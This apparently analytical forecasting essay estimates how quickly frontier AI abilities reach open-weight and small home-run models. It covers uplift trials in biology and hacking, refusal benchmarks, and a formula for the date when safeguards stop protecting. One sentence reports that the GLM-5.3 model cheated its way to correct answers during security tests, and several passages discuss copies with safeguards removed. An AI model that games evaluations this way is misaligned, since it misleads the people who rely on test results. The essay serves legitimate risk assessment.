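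Any damage to a copy is easy to convert into time once somebody has measured it. The frontier is rising 14 points a year, so each index point that a copy loses adds about 26 days to its lag. A loss of two points would add less than two months, and a copy would have to be badly damaged before its lag doubled. Results on single exams, such as the small losses that Arditi and colleagues found on MMLU, can't be read as index points, so for now this conversion only shows how much the damage could matter.

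The bigger gap in the evidence concerns biology. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its hacking results. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biology questions and found that it answered more of them, in more detail, than the American models did. But CAISI graded only whether a model complied and how much detail it gave, not whether the answers were correct. A forecaster who wants a date for biological misuse therefore has to use a lag measured on general tests, which widens the range of the forecast.

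## Measuring how fast capability reaches small models

The lags so far are for the best open-weight models of any size, and the largest of those won't run on a home computer. Small models can run on one, where no company can see how they are used, so we need to measure their lag separately.

### Which models fit on one card

In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated how long frontier performance takes to reach a single consumer graphics card. To decide which models to include, the researchers worked out how much of the card's memory a model needs:

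memory needed = weights + cache + overhead

They assumed that users compress the weights to about 0.54 bytes per parameter. They allowed 6.6 gibibytes (a unit slightly larger than the gigabyte) for the cache, which stores intermediate results for about 8,000 tokens of text the model has already processed. Other software takes about 2 gibibytes more. A model with 27 billion parameters then needs 13.6 + 6.6 + 2.0 = 22.2 gibibytes, which just fits on Nvidia's 24-gigabyte RTX 4090. The newer 32-gigabyte RTX 5090 has room for about 40 billion parameters.

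The researchers fitted one trend line to the best models within these limits and another to the best models of any kind. The lag is the average distance in time between the two lines:

| Measure | What it is | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | A combination of several tests | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro | A broad exam of knowledge and reasoning | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond | Hard science questions | 7.4 months |
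| LM Arena | People's preferences between models' answers | 12.4 months |

Epoch AI summarized this as 6 to 12 months. The agreement among the first three is weaker evidence than it looks, because the index included both exams.

One pair of models from the same data illustrates the averages. EXAONE 4.0 32B, a small model that the Korean company LG released on 15 July 2025, scored 74 percent on GPQA Diamond. The first closed model to do at least as well was OpenAI's o1, which scored 75 percent and came out on 5 December 2024. The lag was 222 days, or 7.3 months. o1 was also the first closed model to match EXAONE on MMLU-Pro and on the index, so the lag is the same on both.

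The lag on LM Arena was probably shorter by July 2025 than its average suggests, so LM Arena may not be the exception it appears to be. The best small model on it that month, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen, had a rating that o1 had first passed less than eight months earlier. Small models were also gaining 125 rating points a year, while frontier models were gaining 80.

The 6 to 12 months are measured from the frontier to the small model, so adding the general open-weight lag would count it twice. Epoch AI warns that the lag in real use may be somewhat longer, because small open-weight models are more likely to be tuned to particular benchmarks. But users can run a model above the size limit by keeping part of it outside the card's memory, which is slow, or by compressing it more, which makes its answers worse. Epoch AI thinks that counting such models would shorten the lag modestly.

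### From GPT-5 to Qwen3.8

The pattern held into 2026. HyperAI Super Neural's *Open-Source Small LLMs Reach GPT‑5‑Level Intelligence* reports results that Artificial Analysis published on 14 April, eight months after OpenAI released GPT-5. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 27B scored 42 on the index, matching GPT-5 at its medium reasoning setting, and Google's Gemma 4 31B scored 39, close to GPT-5 at its low setting.

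Meta released Muse Glimmer, a small model with 30 billion parameters, on 10 August. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) reports scores between 83.5 and 85.7 percent on GPQA Diamond for Muse Glimmer, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.6 27B. GPT-5 had scored 85 percent a year earlier. On 14 August, Alibaba released Qwen3.8 27B, which scored 90.5 percent.

Qwen3.8 attracted attention mainly for its score of 52 on the Artificial Analysis index. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, called it "truly astonishing". The score was one point below those of GLM-5.2, which has 753 billion parameters, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.7 trillion. Qwen3.8's predecessor, Qwen3.6 27B, scored 38 according to Qubrid, a company that sells access to models, so the family gained 14 points without an increase in model size.

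In a comparison yaroslavvb made in June, GPT-5.4 was the first closed model to have matched GLM-5.2 on the index. Qwen3.8 scores just below GLM-5.2, so GPT-5.4 had probably passed Qwen3.8's score too. GPT-5.4 came out in early March, which puts Qwen3.8 roughly five months behind, or slightly more. The lag could be longer, because an earlier closed model may have scored a point or two below GPT-5.4 and still matched Qwen3.8.

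Artificial Analysis has since replaced most of the tests in its index, and the same model now scores 20. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B* lists results on both old and new tests. The model scored 79.8 percent on version 2.1 of Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line, but 5.6 percent on version 4.1.

The drop from 52 to 20 is a good reason to distrust the five-month estimate. When a small model scores around 80 or 90 percent on a test, a better model can't score much higher. The drop doesn't mean that the lag has grown, because harder tests lower every model's score. To recalculate the lag, a forecaster would need the scores of older closed models on the new version. Alibaba has also released a newer small model, Qwen4 35B A3B, so the score of 20 is no longer the latest for the class.

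### Capability density

Qwen3.8 came within a point of a model 28 times its size. In *Densing Law of LLMs*, Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024) proposed a way to measure this kind of progress. They define a model's capability density as

density = effective size ÷ actual size

A model's effective size is the number of parameters a reference model would need to match its score. A 3-billion-parameter model that matches a 9-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3. To estimate effective sizes, Xiao and colleagues trained very small reference models and fitted a curve relating size to prediction error. They used stronger models to fit a second curve relating prediction error to test scores. They then used both curves in reverse to convert a model's score into an effective size.

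They applied this to 29 open-weight models on five benchmarks, and found that the highest density available rose exponentially:

ln(highest density) = A × t + B

Here t is the number of days since Meta released its first Llama model in February 2023, and A was about 0.0073. Density therefore doubles every ln 2 ÷ 0.0073 ≈ 95 days, or roughly three months. The later journal version used 51 models and found a doubling time of about 3.5 months up to April 2025, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*.

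If a large model is as dense as any of its time, the law implies how long its ability should take to reach a small one:

wait in months = 3.5 × log₂(size of large model ÷ size of small model)

GLM-5.2 has 753 billion parameters, about 28 times as many as a model with 27 billion. That ratio is 4.8 doublings, which would take about 17 months at about 3.5 months per doubling, but Qwen3.8 took two months.

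The most likely explanation is that GLM-5.2 was not especially dense. Xiao and colleagues noticed the same about Llama-3.1-405B, which was among the best open-weight models but far from the densest. They suggest that developers can't afford to optimise training fully at that size. Tuning to the tests may also explain part of the surprise. Either way, the formula can badly overestimate the wait for very large models, which are usually the ones forecasters care about, so measured lags are a better guide.

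The law has other weaknesses. Xiao and colleagues say the growth rate depends on the benchmarks and reference models used. They tested only base models, which have not had the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and reason at length. *Or, did a chief scientist of an AI assistant startup conclusively show*, a critique of a later paper on the same subject, calls the law "very suspect" but defers its reasons to a possible follow-up.

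### Where the gains come from

Xiao and colleagues attribute most of the increase in density to more and better training data. Meta trained the first Llama on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama-3 on 15 trillion that were more carefully cleaned. Epoch AI found that training data per active parameter in open-weight models had grown by a factor of 3.1 a year since 2022. Recent models get about 20 times as much data per parameter as a well-known 2022 study recommended for making the best use of a training budget. But a developer who wants a model that is cheap to run has good reason to train a small one for much longer.

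Distillation is the second source of progress, and it matters most for this forecast. A developer trains a small model, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher. Qwen2.5 32B scored 47 percent on GPQA Diamond in September 2024. Four months later, a Qwen model of the same size that DeepSeek had distilled from its much larger R1 scored 62 percent.

Meta used a more elaborate form of distillation for Muse Glimmer. According to *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), the company's technical report, the student model writes its own answers while the larger Muse Spark evaluates each step, so that the student learns to recover when an answer starts to go wrong. Meta found that this consistently improved the results of later training. According to Raschka's *Muse Glimmer 30B Architecture Notes*, Muse Spark is available only through Meta's service. Distillation can therefore put part of a closed model's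 ability on home computers even if nobody publishes the closed model's weights.

Xiao and colleagues found that distilled and pruned models (pruning removes parts of a network) usually had a lower density than the models they came from. They suspect that the developers hadn't trained the smaller models for long enough. The finding doesn't necessarily count against distillation, because a distilled model can be less dense than its teacher and still be the best model of its size.

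After distillation, Meta trained Muse Glimmer by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned high scores. This stage also taught Muse Glimmer to reason for longer or shorter on request. Qwen3.8 has similar settings. According to Artificial Analysis, it scores 10 on the current index with reasoning switched off and 20 at the highest setting, where each task takes more than twice as long.

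Compression lets a home computer run more capable models, though it doesn't add to their ability. LMSYS's *SGLang Adds Day-0 Support for Muse Glimmer* (2026) recommends an H100, a data-centre card, for the full-precision version, and describes a compressed version of about 19.5 gigabytes. Notebookcheck's *Meta Muse Glimmer runs offline on one GPU* lists the RTX 4090 among the cards that can run the model. By Epoch AI's formula, a model with 30 billion parameters would need 23.7 gibibytes and wouldn't quite fit on that card. The formula probably overestimates the size of Muse Glimmer's cache, because three of every four layers in the model attend to only the last 2,048 tokens.

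Better hardware helps too, but more slowly. The move from the RTX 4090 to the RTX 5090 raised Epoch AI's size limit from 28 to 40 billion parameters, which is less than a doubling.

### The access effect and the performance effect

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains why old capabilities spread while the leading developers stay ahead. In its model, a dollar buys more computing over time, and the same amount of computing produces better performance. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

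This has two consequences. The *access effect* is that a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more people can reach it. The *performance effect* is that a given budget buys better performance, including for the richest developers. *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020) had described the same two effects for training data. Pilz and colleagues conclude that dangerous capabilities will probably appear first in the models of the largest investors and then spread.

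The analysis is about the cost of training a model, but the distinction also applies to running one. Somebody with a single graphics card can run a better model each year, which is the performance effect. A forecast of when weak capability stops protecting against a given harm depends on the access effect, because the capability needed to cause that harm stays fixed. A model that gives a novice enough help to succeed is still dangerous when frontier models are far more capable.

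Pilz and colleagues suggest that leading developers could still use their stronger models for defence, by finding software flaws before weaker models can exploit them, but they warn that biotechnology may heavily favour the attacker. They also note that publishing a model's weights removes the investment barrier. A home user therefore only has to wait for somebody else to train a good small model and release it, even if training one is still too expensive for the user.

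### What small models still do badly

Reasoning methods can be compressed into fewer parameters, but obscure facts mostly have to be stored one by one. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested this with 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity, on subjects such as the year an institution was founded or the field a little-known researcher works in. Among 100 open-weight models, accuracy at a given model size rose by only 0.13 percentage points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. Li calculates that the densing law would predict a rise of 1.29 points a month. Larger models scored higher in every generation.

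Li presents this as refuting the densing law. *Or, did a chief scientist of an AI assistant startup conclusively show* disagrees, arguing that the result shows only that open-weight models of a given size aren't getting better at Li's questions. That reading seems fairer, since Xiao and colleagues measured density mainly on reasoning and coding. The limit on recall still looks real. Qwen3.8, despite doing well elsewhere, correctly answered only 17.3 percent of the questions on Artificial Analysis's test of factual knowledge.

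How much protection this gives depends on the harm. Nobody has shown how much of the knowledge needed for a biological weapon is as obscure as the founding year of a provincial museum. Users can also supply documents, and the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* used supplied text well. But finding the right documents takes some expertise, and searching for them online reduces the privacy that made the small model attractive.

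Small models also struggle with long tasks. In *Benchmarking Self-Hosted LLMs for Offensive Security*, McGrath (2026) had models that run on a company's own hardware attack a practice website with deliberate security flaws. The models included Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.5 27B and the 24-billion-parameter Devstral Small 2. According to a summary by Mark0, they had pass rates of up to 98.5 percent on single-step attacks but faltered on attacks that needed several steps. The evidence is thin, as McGrath notes that only about a quarter of the papers in one survey of AI hacking research had tested local or small models.

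Qwen3.8 is newer than any of these models, but it scored only 5.6 percent on the latest Terminal-Bench, which suggests that the weakness remains. For harms where a good explanation or a single step is enough, 6 to 12 months still seems a reasonable lag to use in late 2026. For harms that need a model to carry out a long plan by itself, the upper end should be considerably higher, perhaps 18 months or more, though that figure is a guess.

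Memory limits make long tasks harder still. Epoch AI notes that reasoning models can average 20,000 tokens of output, which increases the cache from about 6.6 to 15 gibibytes. By the same formula, the largest model that fits then falls from about 40 billion parameters to 25 billion on an RTX 5090, and from 27 billion to about 11 billion on an RTX 4090. So the settings that produce a small model's best scores are also the hardest to run on a home computer. Designs like Muse Glimmer's relax this limit. Muse Glimmer can handle up to 131,000 tokens at once, and Raschka says Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4 support twice that.

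The price of the graphics card also matters. In August 2025 an RTX 5090 cost just under $2,500, well over the $1,000 allowed to the novice in the biology question. Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years, but a shortage of chips or memory could temporarily raise prices. That would delay the date for a novice who has to buy a computer, but not for one who already owns a good gaming machine. A novice who can't afford to buy one could still rent.

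## Testing whether a model helps people do harm

A forecaster who knows the lag can estimate when unguarded models will match a particular closed model. The next thing to find out is how much a model that good would help somebody cause harm. Researchers have four main kinds of test for this, listed here from weakest to strongest as evidence of uplift:

| Test | What testers do | What a good score can show | What remains unknown |
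|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge test | Ask questions with known answers | The model has relevant facts and can reason about them | Whether a person could use them |
| Expert-graded answers | Have specialists, or software with their marking scheme, grade long answers | The advice is sound on paper | Whether a person could follow it |
| Agent task | Give the model tools and a goal in a practice environment | The model can do that part of the work itself | Whether it would succeed outside the test, or at work that needs hands |
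| Randomised trial | Assign people at random to work with or without the model | How much the model changes their success | Whether the result holds for other people, tasks and models |

### Tests that leave people out

Knowledge tests are most informative when a model does badly. A model that can't answer basic questions about a subject is unlikely to guide anyone through it, provided the testers tried hard to get the answers out of it. A high score is much weaker evidence that a model can help. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) cites a test by Götting and colleagues on which the leading model of 2025 outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists at troubleshooting. Yet models of about that generation didn't clearly change how many novices finished a series of tasks in a real laboratory.

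Graded answers can get closer to practical work. OpenAI had biologists with PhDs write out procedures they had used that weren't online, then describe what happened after somebody made a mistake. The model had to find the mistake. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, report that twelve independent experts answered some of the same questions to set a human standard. But experts wrote the questions in technical language and included the relevant details. A novice whose experiment has failed may not know which details matter or when an answer is wrong.

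In an agent task, the model acts instead of advising a person. For hacking, this can be nearly as good as a trial with people, because the model may be able to do most of the work. The security company Irregular ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers against short technical problems, longer attack scenarios and real software. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the model did best on the short problems, three of which required several steps and a change of approach after a first attempt failed. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the later GLM-5.3 cheated when Irregular tested it. Scores can therefore mislead, and testers need to read what a model did as well as count its successes. For biology, agent tasks cover only work done on a computer.

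A randomised trial measures uplift directly. Researchers randomly choose which volunteers get the model, so the groups with and without it should otherwise be alike, and the difference in their success rates estimates how much the model helped. But trials are slow and expensive, and researchers can't ask volunteers to make a real weapon, so even these tests use harmless substitute tasks.

### The laboratory trial with 153 novices

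*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind, which ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from 26 June to 22 August 2025. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and about half were studying biological sciences. They had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They worked in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions.

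The study randomly assigned 76 participants to work with the internet alone and 77 to work with the internet and frontier models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the developers' safety filters. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before the assignment. The internet group could watch videos and read forums but couldn't ask anyone for help, and the network blocked their access to language models.

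The five tasks together stood in for building a virus from its known genetic sequence. Participants had to measure small amounts of liquid accurately, keep human cells alive, assemble pieces of DNA, produce a virus that is not known to cause disease, and measure RNA. They received goals but no instructions, chose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and could retry as often as they liked. The assessors didn't know which group had submitted each sample.

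The preregistered main outcome was completing the three core tasks: cell culture, DNA assembly and virus production. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without (6.6 percent). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the study detected no help from the models on this measure.

The models may have helped with parts of the work. In cell culture, 68.8 percent of the people with models succeeded, against 55.3 percent of those without, a difference just short of statistical significance. The group with models also succeeded about six days earlier. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7 and 62.5 percent, a statistically significant difference. That comparison is a little weaker, because excluding people who dropped out can make the two groups less alike.

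Hong and colleagues also divided the four tasks after the liquid-measuring exercise into 22 steps. The group with models completed 21 of these steps at a higher rate than the group without them. Pooling the evidence from all five tasks, the researchers estimated that models multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42. The 95 percent credible interval was 0.74 to 2.62, which includes the possibility of no benefit. They chose this pooled analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

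### What the null result excludes

The novice biology question was whether a model would raise the success rate by at least 10 percentage points. A standard method applied to the counts in this trial gives a 95 percent interval for the difference, from a loss of about 10 points to a gain of about 7. A gain of 10 points therefore looks unlikely for these models, with these people, in eight weeks.

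The interval for the ratio is also consistent with a much more worrying result, in which success became 2.6 times as likely. When success is rare, a large ratio can go with a small difference. If 3 percent of novices would succeed without a model, multiplying that by 2.6 adds less than 5 percentage points, but among a thousand people who tried, the number of successes would rise from 30 to 78. The ratio therefore matters as well as the difference if the concern is that many people will try.

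The trial was also less sensitive than its designers intended. They had planned for success rates of 18.8 percent without models and 40.4 percent with them, but the actual rates were far lower. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling.

Parts of the study's design made the work easier than it would be for a real wrongdoer. Participants didn't have to set up a laboratory or obtain materials, and they did the tasks separately instead of combining them into one project. Other rules made it harder, such as the ban on studying between sessions. The result doesn't carry over to people with real laboratory training, and Hong and colleagues say it may not be appropriate as an estimate of the worst case. The main limitation is that the study covers only the models of one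 summer. The null result is good evidence that those models did not turn most novices into competent virologists, but it is almost no evidence about the models of late 2026.

### Novices at a computer

Zhang and colleagues tested novices with models from the same period and found large benefits. Their participants answered hard biology questions and did biology-related programming tasks, but did no laboratory work. Ten people without a scientific background did the written tests over two months, alternating between working with and without models. Another 47 people with scientific or technical training and some programming experience usually did one longer task each. Some tasks allowed up to 13 hours.

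Overall, in Zhang and colleagues' study, novices with models had 4.16 times the odds of answering correctly as novices with only the internet, with a 95 percent interval of 2.63 to 6.87. The paper describes them as 4.16 times as accurate, but accuracy rose from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent, roughly three and a half times as high. On the virology troubleshooting test, novices scored 5.1 percent without models and 27.7 percent with them, while experts without models scored 22.2 percent. Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores.

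Novices with access to models often did worse than the models alone. On a test of molecular biology, the best model scored 49 percent alone, while novices with access to models scored 25 percent. The novices were evidently rejecting some good answers or prompting the models poorly. On a difficult general exam, however, people and models together did better than both the average model and the best model alone.

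Anthropic's 2025 trials of bioweapons planning also tested what people could work out rather than what they could make. Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic found notable uplift in planning how to acquire such weapons, and that this contributed to its decision to release Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections. They also criticize earlier uplift studies for being extremely small, some with only 8 to 10 participants. With so few people, one unusually able participant can change the result a good deal. It was reasonable for Anthropic to act on such a trial as a precaution, but forecasters shouldn't take a precise figure for uplift from it.

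### Why the trials disagree

The most important difference between written tasks and laboratory work is that a model can finish a written task by itself, so a novice who copies its answer gets credit without having to understand it. In the laboratory, somebody still has to handle the cells. Both groups in Hong and colleagues' trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, probably because some manual skills are easier to show than to describe.

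The models also made mistakes that mattered more in the laboratory. For the DNA task, they often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People with models sent in their first orders sooner than people without them, but ordered the right things at about the same rate. Between the second week and the eighth, they became less convinced that the models were helping, while the people without models became more convinced that models would have helped.

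Measured uplift also depends on what the comparison group has to work with. On one of Zhang and colleagues' tasks, a long virology problem, novices without models scored 58 percent and those with models scored 53 percent. The researchers had given everybody the scientific paper the problem was based on, so nobody needed a model to find it. The result is messy because they had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to help. Still, it suggests that some of the uplift on the other tests came from help finding the right information, so a wrongdoer who already had that information would get less uplift.

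Part of the disagreement comes from comparing a ratio of rates with a ratio of odds. In the cell culture task, the rates of 68.8 and 55.3 percent give a ratio of 1.25. The odds ratio for the same result is about 1.8, which is still much smaller than the other odds ratio of 4.16, but the contrast is less extreme than it appears from the published headlines.

The two studies are compatible if mid-2025 models gave novices a lot of help with knowledge but only modest, uncertain help with laboratory work, which seems the most natural reading. A forecast about producing a pathogen should therefore rely mainly on the laboratory trial, and one about design or planning should rely mainly on the computer-based study. Zhang and colleagues' written results come from only ten people, some participants had evaluated language models before, and the effect could easily differ in size in another group.

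### OpenAI's worst-case test, a year on

OpenAI's August 2025 test of gpt-oss had no human participants, but it is the fullest published attempt to find out what a skilled attacker could get from an open-weight model. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI wanted to know whether attackers could train the model further to reach the High level in biology and chemistry or in hacking, and whether releasing it would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open-weight models.

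Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could improve an existing model but not build one from scratch. They trained one copy of gpt-oss on biology, with access to a web browser, and another on hacking competitions. They compared these copies with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had judged to be below High capability. For the biology comparison, they used a version of o3 that doesn't refuse requests.

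The biology copy beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own tests and did worse than o3 on the rest. It did about as well as o3 on a set of outside tests from SecureBio. The biology copy was generally the strongest of the open-weight models, though often only slightly. Before the extra training, another open-weight model matched or nearly matched gpt-oss on most of the biology tests. The hacking copy improved very little, and none of the models, including o3, got through any of the practice networks without hints. OpenAI answered no to both questions.

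Wallace and colleagues gave no extra training to the other open-weight models they compared with gpt-oss, so they underestimated what an attacker could already get elsewhere. This probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous, which makes their conclusion that it adds little risk more believable.

The method has held up better than the standard. CAISI rated GLM-5.2 on par overall with GPT-5.2, a closed model released five months after OpenAI first treated one of its models as High in biology. General ability doesn't prove ability in biology, but we shouldn't assume that the answer to the first question is still "no" for the best open-weight models. The evidence is clearer for hacking. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits by itself.

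The baseline for the second question rises with every strong release, which makes the test easier to pass. Developers still rely on such comparisons. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, bases its reassuring judgement on chemistry partly on the claim that Beam's knowledge is comparable to that of other open-weight models. It also makes the more useful claim that this knowledge stays at the level of general, publicly available science.

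Wallace and colleagues warned that a series of open-weight releases could reach High or Critical levels without a clear jump in any one release, and they recommended looking at absolute risk as well.

### Willing models and useful answers

SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, tested GLM-5.2 in 2026 on hacking and on biology with both peaceful and harmful uses. GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking tests on it. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, which relays a TechCrunch report, says that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on this kind of work.

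The lack of refusals is a separate finding from the few months' lag in ability. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI connected the two when he said that "the frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk", meaning that a weaker model that never refuses can be more dangerous than a stronger one that does. Tasks like these didn't require a copy with its safeguards removed, so the delay between release and an unguarded version was zero days. That may not hold for requests that openly mention a weapon, and a refusal count can't show whether the biology answers would have helped a novice.

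Tech Against Terrorism (2026) tried to grade a model's willingness and usefulness separately. It launched its benchmark at the United Nations on 1 July, after a pilot that covered 26 of the 152 kinds of terrorist misuse it had listed. The testers put each request to a model only once, without following up or trying to trick it.

When the testers changed the stated purpose of a request from causing harm to doing research but kept the technical content the same, compliance rose from 17 to 42 percent. In another 15 percent of all responses, the model began with a refusal or warning and then supplied the content anyway. Software that checked only for an opening refusal would have counted those responses as safe.

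The testers judged usefulness by running equivalent web searches, gathering what a competent person could have found in a similar time, and grading how much each response added. About a third of responses gave real help beyond what the searches found. On chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, where the testers also considered accuracy, 15 of the 27 models gave at least one answer that went beyond publicly available information, and nine gave technically accurate instructions. A single such answer was enough for a model to be counted, so these counts don't measure how often models fail. Nobody tried to use the answers, so the test didn't measure what people could achieve with them.

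The organisation also tracks real incidents, and by July it had recorded more than 30 public cases in which AI assisted a plot or attack. These cases prove that people use models in plots and attacks, but they rarely show whether the person would have managed without one, because there is no comparison group.

### How to misread the results

A model can answer a harmful request willingly and confidently and still mislead the person who asked, but people often treat compliance as accuracy because refusals are easy to count. In Zhang and colleagues' study, novices who had used models and said they were completely certain of an answer were right only about 45 percent of the time. The two models stripped of safeguards in Tech Against Terrorism's pilot complied at a very high rate, but that rate is only an upper limit on how often they help, and the real figure may be much lower.

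Testing with safeguards on leads to the opposite mistake of underestimating what the model can do. On a set of long-answer questions about biological threats, the released version of gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer. A copy that OpenAI trained further scored above the expert standard.

Too little elicitation also makes a model look safer than it is. Wallace and colleagues list several methods they didn't fully try, such as more elaborate tools, larger training sets and restoring the documents that OpenAI had filtered out. Participants in a trial may also underuse a model. In the laboratory trial, 40 percent of the participants with models never uploaded a picture, although a photograph of sick cells might have been the most useful thing they could show the model. It isn't clear how much this hurt their results, because participants who uploaded more pictures or used the models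 more heavily did no better at cell culture.

The right amount of elicitation depends on the actor. Millions of dollars of extra training is a fair test for a state or a rich criminal group, but far too much for a novice unless somebody else is likely to publish the result. Four hours of instruction in the summer of 2025 is probably too little for a novice in 2028, who will have used these systems for years and may have software that automatically sends the model the right questions.

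Finally, trials tend to finish after their models are obsolete. Hong and colleagues' participants stopped work in August 2025, and the results came out on 18 February 2026. GPT-5 was available for only the last two weeks of the trial. The delay matters less for unguarded models than for closed ones. The best open-weight models lag closed ones by 3 to 10 months, so they probably caught up with most of the trial's models between late summer 2025 and spring 2026. The results may therefore have described unguarded models fairly well around the time of publication, but as of December 2026 they no longer do.

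Researchers could shorten the delay by repeating the trial with each new generation of models, keeping the laboratory, tasks and scoring fixed. The repeated trials would probably have to be smaller, and with completion rates around 6 percent, researchers would learn almost nothing from the final outcome of a small trial. Counting the steps each person completes would give them much more to compare.

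## Calculating a date, with biology as the example

A forecaster who has these measurements can add them up. The sum starts on the date a frontier model reaches the threshold, then adds the time the same ability takes to reach somebody who has no safeguards in the way:

date of lapse = date a frontier model crosses the threshold + lag of the chosen class of model + delay until an unguarded copy appears ± correction for elicitation

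The arithmetic is easy, but for biology, nearly all the difficulty is in estimating the first term. The answer can fall in 2025 or in the 2030s, depending on what counts as crossing the threshold.

### A range for each term

The crossing date should fall between the release of the last model that testers were confident was below the threshold and the release of the first that clearly passed it. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) states that Claude Sonnet 3.7 did not need the stricter protections, but that models in the near future faced an increasing risk of reaching the threshold. Sonnet 3.7 came out on 24 February 2025, so by Anthropic's judgement the crossing came after that. No later release sets a firm upper limit on the crossing date, because Anthropic treats its newer models as having passed the threshold only as a precaution.

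The lag depends on what the actor can run. It is about 3 to 10 months for large open-weight models, which a novice would rent or use through a hosted service, and 6 to 12 months for small models on a home computer. Nobody has measured the lag for biology in particular, so there is no good reason to narrow either range. It could be longer than the general lag if open-weight developers carefully filter dangerous material out of their training data.

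A week is a fair central guess for the delay, and a month is a cautious one. The guess becomes zero if the original model never refused the request.

The correction for elicitation adjusts the date for how much the actor can get out of a model compared with the testers. The date moves earlier if a determined actor can get more than the testers did, and later if a less skilled one gets less. The size of the correction can be roughly estimated with the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which models gain about one point every 26 days. A novice who gets 3.5 points less out of a model than a professional tester would therefore wait about three months longer for the same help. A range of three months earlier to three months later seems reasonable, though it is a guess.

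Adding all the low ends together, and then all the high ends, makes the total range too wide, because the errors are unlikely to all point the same way. If they are independent, a forecaster can combine the half-widths of the ranges as a root of squares. For large open-weight models these are 3.5 months for the lag, about 0.4 for the delay and 3 for elicitation:

√(3.5² + 0.4² + 3²) ≈ 4.6 months

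Adding the errors directly gives 6.9. The errors aren't fully independent, because weak elicitation of open-weight models can make a measured lag too long. The right figure is therefore probably between the two.

### Starting from a precaution

Anthropic's decision to release Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 gives the first term an exact date. The company announced it on 22 May 2025, according to Crouse (2025), in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*. With a delay of a week and no correction for elicitation, the formula gives:

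| Class of model | Lag | Date of lapse |
|---|---|---|
| Large open-weight models | 3 to 10 months | August 2025 to March 2026 |
| Small models on consumer hardware | 6 to 12 months | November 2025 to May 2026 |

A one-month delay would move the late ends of the ranges to April and June 2026, but both ranges have passed either way. OpenAI first gave a High rating in biology in July 2025, also as a precaution. Starting from that date gives a range of October 2025 to May 2026 for large open-weight models, so the choice of company makes little difference.

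Opus 4 may not have been the first model with that much ability. In Epoch AI's data, OpenAI's o3 came out five weeks earlier and outscored Opus 4 on three of four general measures, including 67 to 55 on the Artificial Analysis index as it then stood. OpenAI judged o3 to be below its High threshold, so the two companies made opposite decisions about models of similar general ability. The thresholds differ in wording, and general scores are a poor guide to biology, but a trigger date clearly reflects a company's caution as well as its model's ability. Anthropic also gave a practical reason for moving early, which was that it could develop and refine the protections before it needed them.

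Starting from o3 would make every date only five weeks earlier. The larger worry is that models crossed the threshold much later than May 2025, or that Opus 4 was far below it.

The rest of the sum can be checked against GPQA Diamond, the test of hard science questions. Opus 4 scored 80 percent, and the best small model of July 2025 scored 74 percent. Google's Gemma 4 31B, which was out by mid-April 2026, scored at least 83.5 percent, so a model that fits on one graphics card had passed Opus 4 within 11 months. That is inside the range of 6 to 12 months and so is consistent with the formula, but it is the result of only one public exam.

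The formula assumes that an ability reaches the public when somebody publishes an equally good model. If somebody stole and leaked a frontier model's weights, the lag would be zero. Anthropic's stricter standard is partly meant to prevent such theft and includes more than 100 security controls. One limits how fast data can leave the company's systems, which would slow a theft because the weights are a very large file. The controls are mainly designed to stop sophisticated non-state attackers, so a forecaster who worries about leaks from state spying should add a small chance of a much earlier date.

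### Counting the same months twice

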